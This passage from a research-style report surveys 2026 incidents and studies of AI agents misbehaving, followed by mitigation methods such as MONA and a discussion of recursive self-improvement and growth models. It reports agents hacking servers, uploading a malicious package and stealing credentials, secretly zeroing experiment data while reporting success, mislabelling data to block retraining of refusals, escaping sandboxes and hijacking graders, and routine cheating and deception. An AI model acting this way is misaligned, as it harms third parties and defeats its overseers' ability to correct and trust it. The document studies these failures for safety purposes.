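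These criticisms explain why the agents had the opportunity to hack and why so many were stuck, but they don't explain the first attempts in May, when agents were working on spreadsheets and had no instructions to hack anything. In *What Happened*, thezvi more convincingly blames both OpenAI and the models for that stage. OpenAI set impossible tasks, failed to check them and gave no reward for reporting the error, but the models also tried to hack OpenAI rather than fail a task.

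Whether this was loss of control depends on what counts as being able to stop the agents readily. OpenAI began stopping the tests within about a day of understanding what was happening, and by July 25 it had halted all use and training of the persistent model. But almost ten weeks had passed since the first note on the server, and for most of that time the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know they had a reason to.

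## Evidence from other models, and attempts to train persistence with limits

Anthropic checked its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in seven runs, each lasting between roughly 10 and 34 hours. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. All seven runs were hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

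In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then made the environment look more real and reran the model from points in the transcript. The model generally kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when that could do harm.

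Each run involved a single agent, so an agent can break in without encouragement from other agents. Such encouragement complicated the Hugging Face case. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the exercise.

### Cheating on security tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often such behaviour occurs across models. Its tasks also asked models to hack into a simulated system and find a flag, but within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to the goal. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran five models 475 times each and had another model look for cheating in the trajectories.

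All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases. Asking the models can't replace the monitor, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

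AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend. The study also doesn't compare amounts of long-horizon training, which could make cheating more common while better alignment training offsets the increase. Even if the rate stays flat, a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats.

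AISI's most striking case again involved an impossible task, which AISI had accidentally misconfigured. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### What METR found inside four companies

Public models may differ from the ones companies use internally. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden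 a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This fits Shah's prediction that models would optimize only for their score on the current task.

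This finding is limited because METR relied heavily on what companies had noticed and chose to share, and its assessment covered February and March, before most of the events at OpenAI. An agent that was good at hiding a long-term aim would also have left no evidence of one. This is less of a worry for the models METR studied, because they were noticeably weak at stealth and strategic judgment. Finding no evidence will be less reassuring once models get better at both.

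*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from secureainow, cites METR's finding that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks. That share could be high even if longer tasks don't make agents more inclined to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 3% of all runs, whatever the task. If it honestly solves 60% of short tasks and 15% of long ones, cheating accounts for about 5% of its successes on short tasks and 17% on long ones. The share rises only because honest successes are rarer.

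METR also keeps a public collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions. When it contained 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

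The collection can't show how often any of this happens. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and picked 18 incidents from those evaluations because they looked interesting. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A company could therefore appear to have no incidents because it published nothing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help to explain individual incidents.

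### Models acting on their own judgment

A model might also defy its operator for reasons other than wanting a high score. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces and deliberately searched them for failures. In one, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would change how another model can report on itself, and the project lead has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In the run the paper describes most fully, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success.

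Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did in 20 runs each, though all of them sometimes interfered openly. A model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so in up to about 16% of runs. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. An earlier AISI study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

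Another test by Lynch and colleagues is more relevant to long-term goals. They asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt added that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 16.7% when the prompt instead attached the training penalty to the "compliant" label. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change lowered the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

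These models were falsifying a record to influence the training of future models, an effect well beyond their task and one that Shah's prediction doesn't cover. But there is little reason to think long-horizon training caused this. Each test was a single question and answer, and the models were defending values, such as opposition to mass surveillance, that their developer may well have wanted them to have. Lynch and colleagues had also chosen transcripts that were likely to provoke Claude models, so the much lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more trustworthy.

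### Holding the model fixed

All these comparisons are limited because the finished models differ in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment starts from one model and changes its training. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a partly trained model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments (tasks with their software and graders), all of which they knew to be vulnerable to reward hacking.

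In simulated security tests, the original model never attacked systems without authorisation, but the retrained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it also tried to hijack the grader. Its reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. Where there was no clear grader, it seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no self-preservation, no research sabotage and no pursuit of rewards after the current task.

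This is the best evidence so far that rewarded cheating in training can produce behaviour like that seen in the summer's incidents. It also counts somewhat against the idea that such training automatically produces lasting goals. But it can't separate the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning from the effect of faults in the tasks. That would take a third copy of the model, trained for just as long on 80 environments without such faults. If that copy behaved well, the problem would be faulty rewards rather than long training itself.

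The effects of session length and reasoning budget are even harder to isolate. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories*, described earlier, varied the horizon in training but counted technical errors, not broken rules. *The Hot Mess of AI* varied reasoning budgets but measured how scattered the errors were. Lynch and colleagues changed one budget for a practical reason. When they let Opus 4.8 write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 10,000, its rate of wrong labels rose from 50% to 74.4%. This doesn't necessarily mean the model became more willing to mislabel, because some calls with the smaller budget had run out of tokens before reaching an answer, and unfinished answers didn't count as wrong. Any experiment that gives agents more time has to separate a greater willingness to misbehave from a greater chance of finishing.

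### Repairing tasks and rewarding a good stop

Monitoring agents as they work can stop some harmful actions, but it is safer to train a model that doesn't attempt them, most directly by no longer rewarding cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the work this required. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

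Anthropic thinks this work prevented worse incidents. None of its public models behaved as badly as Qi and colleagues' retrained model in the same simulations. But in a separate test based on the PyPI incident, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to better environments and more alignment training, though it hasn't identified a single root cause of the original behaviour.

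Some broken tasks will always get through, so developers can also reward the model for correctly reporting them. In the earlier calculation, a correct report earned more reward than the shortcut. But the model may then give up on work it could have done. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are broken, and the model reports 90% of those as broken but also 5% of the sound ones. It makes 90 correct reports and 45 false ones, so a third of its reports are wrong, and 45 tasks it might have completed are left undone. Checking each report also takes someone's time.

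The labelling test shows a similar trade-off, although it changed only the prompt, not the training. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls when they had no way to decline, and in at most 27% when they had an explicit option to do so. With that option, they mostly declined and none gave the correct label, so they became less harmful but no more useful. Defining "non-compliant" precisely worked better for Opus 4.8, which then gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. Given the same definition, Mythos Preview mostly refused to answer.

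### Grading the method and remembering the rules

A grader can also score how the agent reached its result, so that an agent that passes the tests by stealing a password scores worse than one that fails honestly. But models can game this kind of score too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model added excessive disclaimers to earn it. Grading the method also takes more work than running a test, because the grader has to read the whole trajectory, and a cautious grader may penalize a legitimate method because it is unfamiliar.

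Inoculation prompting is a method in which the developer adds an instruction to cheat when a training task rewards cheating. The model then learns to cheat when told to, and is less likely to cheat otherwise. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without substantially reducing the skills they wanted. However, they trained the models to imitate examples, which is easier to control than days of trial and error. The method is also limited because a developer can only name the kinds of cheating it already knows about.

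Ordinary safety training may not carry over to long-running agents. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to reward hack went through safety training on chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. The order of training might matter too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports gains in a model's alignment but notes that the study didn't test whether they would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

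Forgotten instructions need a different remedy. Developers can train the model in long sessions where a rule given at the start still matters hours later, and reward it for obeying. As noted earlier, better memory for instructions kept OpenAI's long-running model aligned for longer. This training would probably do little harm to ordinary work, apart from using some space in the context window and risking that the model obeys a rule that no longer applies.

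But memory helps only if the agent follows the rule, and the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often didn't. The prompt also has to state the limit as a rule. Anthropic's incident prompts stated "no internet access" as a fact, and when this turned out to be false, Mythos 5 treated the real internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the sandbox fails to block access.

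### Short-sighted training with human approval

The most ambitious proposal changes what training can reinforce. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind with Shah as its senior author, start from the observation that many reward hacks need several steps. An early step sets up the hack and a later one collects the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the later reward back to the earlier step. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts that link. For the step at time t, the two methods maximise

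$$\text{Ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

where r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and a_t is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. If OpenAI's agents had learned this way, a high score at the end would not have reinforced an earlier attempt to break through an internal server. Only an overseer who approved of the attempt could have done that.

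Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three small settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but that almost any program would pass. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA received the same kinds of reward, and it scored lower but wrote better programs.

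In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Both training methods produced models that almost never triggered the monitor. But under ordinary training, the penalty had led the model to hide nationality in its wording instead of removing it, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

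The third setting comes closest to a controlled test of the training horizon. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The intended solution, pushing in one box, earns 0.90 if it takes 10 steps. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns 1.75 if it takes 25 steps. Agents trained to look only one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. The task and rewards were the same, so the longer horizon caused the difference, but a toy grid can't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

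MONA fails if approval depends on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the loan, the hidden nationality signals came back. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, warns that the same problem arises if the overseer consults a very accurate simulator and approves whatever leads to a good-looking outcome, because the model again has a reason to set up outcomes that only look good. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers, and the model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

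Preventing reward hacking can make an agent much less useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the grid's perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. With the best version, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These were small pilot runs, and Heath attributes the drop to too little optimisation. The agent may also have avoided reward hacking partly because it accomplished so little.

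Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the dangers were still limited and the method gives up good strategies that people can't understand along with the bad ones. Their example is a famous move that experts first took for a mistake when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played it. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. The loss would be small on a routine file migration, where an engineer can easily tell a sensible step from a pointless one, and largest on open-ended research, where a model may have to spend days on an approach that no overseer yet has reason to approve.

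## What recursive self-improvement means

Some of the open-ended research that overseers find hardest to judge in advance is research on AI itself. AI systems do a growing share of this research, and the results go into the next AI systems. People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether they amount to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying in early 2026 that RSI in the broadest sense was "a present phenomenon". In June, Anthropic wrote of RSI, "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible because Hubinger was using a much wider definition.

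### From the ultraintelligent machine to the Gödel machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

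Good's argument makes it plausible that the machine could design something better, but not that every later step would be as large or as easy. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats that as the open question. It also separates an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. If companies could cheaply copy human-level workers as software, the economy might double in size within months, even if none of them invented anything smarter than itself.

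Good's machine starts out above human level, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed that the process could start much lower, with a "seed AI". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argues that once an AI has even primitive intelligence, that intelligence becomes a tool for building the rest. Unlike a chess program that learns better openings and only gets better at chess, a seed AI would also get better at finding improvements to itself, so its next round of changes should go better than the last.

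*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) bases a classification on this distinction. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises its three levels. At the lowest level, code changes itself without getting better, like a computer virus that rewrites itself. In "weak" RSI, a system improves itself using a fixed method and gets diminishing returns. In "strong" RSI, it improves that method. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current language-model agents at the weak level and know of no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong level.

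The strictest mathematical version came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with one program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own starting code, its environment and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

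$$U(\text{switch to the new program now}) > U(\text{keep the current program})$$

When the machine finds a proof, it switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current program also means continuing to search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would give an expected reward of 110, but the machine could expect 115 by searching a little longer. The statement that switching now is better would then be false, so the machine keeps searching.

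The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true, and the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Practical systems therefore do without proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent agent that rewrites its own code, judges its changes by benchmark scores. This makes self-improvement feasible but brings back the problem of reward hacking.

### Current definitions

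Anthropic's narrow definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company thinks it likely that AI will do most of the development while people still set research directions and judge the results, but it doesn't count this as full RSI.

At the other extreme, Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Its definition covers both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

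Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, also define RSI broadly. For them it is AI helping with its own research and development, which leads to better AI that can help even more. They describe three routes:

- **Code and designs.** A model writes a better training algorithm or improves the layout of a chip.
- **Data.** A model spends a long time finding a proof, and the next model learns from the finished proof. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from its own games in a similar way, without any change to its design.
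- **Many agents.** Agents that specialise need less effort for each job, and the group reinvests the savings in more agents and new specialities.

Genewein and colleagues think weak loops that still include people are "arguably already at play". They are less sure about the third route, because today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, also from Google DeepMind, proposes a criterion that researchers could in principle measure. Let w_t(q) be the least work that system number t needs to make an improvement of size q. Each system must help produce its successor, and the successor must find the next improvement easier:

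$$w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q)$$

Alternatively, the successor can make a larger improvement with the same resources. Either way, the gains must continue along a sequence of systems, with each gain measured relative to the system that makes it. Suppose a model needs 1,000 hours of computing to build a successor that is 10% better. The successor could make that same improvement to the original model in 100 hours, but needs 1,500 hours to build a system 10% better than itself. This isn't RSI in Sunehag's sense, because the successor needs more computing than the original model did for the same relative gain.

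By the same criterion, faster progress alone doesn't establish RSI, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips. The result may also depend on whether human or machine work is counted. Suppose one new model takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and 10 million hours of computing, and the next comparable improvement takes 400 hours of researchers' time and 30 million hours of computing. If researchers' time was the bottleneck, progress speeds up even though the computing time triples. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately.

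Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, focus on who or what decides that a change is an improvement. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. In "open-ended" RSI, the system also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement, and no fixed outside standard remains. They surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study the bounded kind, usually with people auditing the results. Similarly, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that in 69% of 45 systems the loop relied on a target that a machine can check, and that in most of the 45 "nothing improves the loop" itself.

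Anthropic's definition and Chen and colleagues' open-ended kind are demanding in different ways. If AI systems built each new model without any people but always aimed at the same tests, Anthropic would call that RSI, while Chen and colleagues would call it bounded. The difference matters for control because fixed tests at least let people know what the system is optimising for. If the system also rewrites the tests, its scores can keep rising while its behaviour moves away from anything people asked for.

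### A ladder of automation

A company that wants to train its models more cheaply could automate the work to different degrees:

1. **A tool that speeds up researchers.** A researcher decides to try a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights in training), and a model writes the code.
2. **An agent that runs set experiments.** The researcher supplies ten optimizers and a measure of success. The agent tests them all and reports the best.
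3. **An automated AI researcher.** The system decides that the optimizer isn't the main problem and studies the training data instead. People decide whether its findings go into the next model.
4. **A closed loop without people.** AI systems choose the projects, do the research, and train and approve the next model, which then does the same.
5. **An intelligence explosion.** The process continues until AI is far beyond human ability.

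The table shows which rungs satisfy the definitions of Genewein and colleagues, Sunehag, Anthropic, and Chen and colleagues, in that order.

| Rung | AI helps its own research | Each successor improves more easily | AI builds its successor alone | AI also changes its own standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes, weakly | Depends on results | No | No |
| Agent with set experiments | Yes, weakly | Depends on results | No | No |
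| Automated AI researcher | Yes | Depends on results | No | No |
| Closed loop | Yes | Depends on results | Yes | Only if it rewrites its tests |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Depends on results | Only if people are out of the loop | Only if it rewrites its tests |

Sunehag's column never changes because his criterion concerns results, while the lower four rungs describe who does the work. A closed loop could run without people and still stall after two generations. An intelligence explosion could in principle begin while people still approve every new model, if they approve quickly. It could also come from rapid growth in computing power, even if each improvement takes more work than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly places the start of self-amplifying progress at a threshold in how strongly improvements feed back, rather than at a particular level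 of intelligence.

Real projects can fall between rungs. In one of Anthropic's studies, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which goes beyond running a set list of experiments. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents didn't choose their own questions either.

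### Hard cases

**A compiler that compiles itself.** A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces unusually fast programs, and translates it with an old compiler. The resulting compiler is slow, taking ten minutes on a large job. It then translates its own source code into a faster version of itself, which does the same job in six minutes. If the faster version translates the same source code again, it produces an exact copy of itself, because both versions follow the same instructions. Every later version therefore also takes six minutes.

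*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the changes, and using the revised system for further work and improvement. A compiler that produces a faster version of itself would arguably meet this definition if it were AI. It fails Sunehag's criterion because the faster version can't improve itself at all. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares such a compiler to buying a single bond without reinvesting the returns.

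Suppose a customer-service model that can edit its own prompt keeps confusing orders, so it adds "check the order number first" to its standing instructions. This lasting change makes it better at customer service but not at editing instructions. If it instead added "record which of your edits reduced complaints", its next edits might be better, which would be a small recursive gain. The model's weights stay the same in both cases, which probably limits how much it can improve this way. Zhang and colleagues report that when models repeatedly revise their own work, the gains usually level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision often makes their reasoning worse.

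In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE², a system at Weco AI in which one agent proposed changes to a research agent's code. The system ran each changed version on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and kept it if it beat the best version so far on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 changes and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the system hadn't selected for this.

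Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, and it fits the broad definitions. But in the main run, a human-built agent proposed all the changes and was never itself improved. It also ran on a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting. The team also tried one of the improved agents in its place. That agent kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy, and more runs too expensive, to show whether it was better at finding them than the human-built agent. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

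The timing of the gains is consistent with the rewriter not getting better. The first two successful changes came within six attempts, and the other five took 79 more.

According to Transformer, Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its models had made its own training more efficient. Suppose a model finds a change to the training code that lets the company train its successor with 10% less computing. If the company simply uses less computing, the successor is no more capable, much like the faster compiler. If the company uses the saved computing for more training, the successor may be better at finding the next speedup, though the easiest one has already been found. Genewein and colleagues' definition can cover either case. For Sunehag, whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how much work the next comparable speedup takes.

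At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code but people choose the projects. This counts as recursive self-improvement under Forethought's definition but not under Anthropic's own. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that greater AI participation doesn't by itself show a sustained process of improvement. They reserve the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI does much of the work with limited human direction, and want anyone who uses the term to specify how much people are involved and where.

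That is a sensible rule, because two companies could both use AI to write 90% of their code but have very different amounts of control over it. Engineers at one might read every change before using it, while at the other, a second model might approve the changes and engineers might see only a weekly summary.

### What remains in dispute

Much of the public argument in June 2026 was about what counts as RSI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's essay by writing that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The two companies had reported similar shares of AI-written code, so this may not mean that OpenAI was further ahead. Many observers replied that agents that carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the whole effort. That is an objection to calling current systems RSI in Anthropic's sense, which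 Anthropic hadn't done.

Companies also have reasons to prefer one definition over another. A broad definition makes ordinary coding agents sound like the start of something historic, which helps attract investors. Michael Spencer, an analyst quoted in the article, says the latest very large early-stage funding rounds went to startups focused on RSI. A narrow definition lets a company say that the dangerous stage hasn't begun, even if its employees already check very little of the work.

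If RSI means any AI contribution to building better AI, it already exists and began before the current coding agents. Genewein and colleagues' examples of weak loops include software that automatically searches for better neural-network designs or tunes training settings. A definition this broad can't serve as a warning sign, because AI already met it when people controlled every important step.

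If recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI building its successor alone, neither Anthropic nor its critics think it has happened. They disagree about whether it will, and how soon. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of the year at 10%. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was less convinced about RSI than some others, and Arun Rao of UCLA expected it to take longer than Anthropic does.

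A central question is whether models can learn research judgment, such as knowing which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic thinks this may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, but concedes that it may not come from more computing and data. The company also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models already do this well. If so, the need for people to choose projects is a smaller obstacle to automation than it seems. But this supports faster research under human direction better than it supports a closed loop, because someone, or something, must still decide what to scale up next.

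Under Sunehag's definition, the dispute is about measurement. To settle it, a company would have to report how much human work and computing each of several successive models needed for comparable improvements. The dispute can't be settled with figures on the share of code that AI writes.

The dispute over open-ended RSI is about evaluation. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to produce reliable tests quickly enough for systems that surpass people. Because a self-improving system optimizes hard against its tests, it may exhaust them or learn to exploit their flaws. Optimists can reply that AI could help write better tests, but people would then need a way to check those tests too.

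## When self-improvement would sustain itself

AI that helps to build AI doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster. Each gain lets AI do more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so the next gain takes more work. Experiments also need chips, and better software doesn't produce more of them.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the problem of rising difficulty with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. But if the second doubling takes only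 three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

### The growth model

Economists usually describe this balance with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

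$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,N^{L}A^{1-B}$$

A is the level of AI software, N is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. L is the return to labour, so doubling N multiplies the percentage growth rate of A by 2^L. B measures how much harder progress gets as A rises, so with the same labour, each doubling of A divides that growth rate by 2^B.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, A also determines N, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of N and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, with k as a new constant:

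$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{L-B}$$

If L/B is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so the acceleration sustains itself. If L/B is less than 1, the growth rate falls. If L/B is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the pace in 2025. Each doubling then takes about 0.87 times as long as the last if L is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long if L is 0.8.

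| Time in months | L = 1.2 | L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| All ten doublings | 35 | 121 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as good, take three years in the first case and ten in the second. But the two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the efficiency of training language models had doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. With that much uncertainty, nobody would notice the doubling time falling from 6 months to 5.2.

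*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates L/B by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, while the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1. Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort because it misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on a design feature that came largely from computer vision.

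Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what these estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gave L = 1.40 and B = 1.01, and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so work that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

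An L of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Jones assumed that L was at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better chips. They also list reasons why the true ratio could be higher. For example, a more capable AI counts in the equation as a larger number of researchers, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

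### Where the acceleration would end

With L at 1.2, the doubling times in the table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) of the University of Oxford treats this kind of infinity in an equation as a sign that some limit it leaves out will become important. The equation can still be accurate up to that point, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food.

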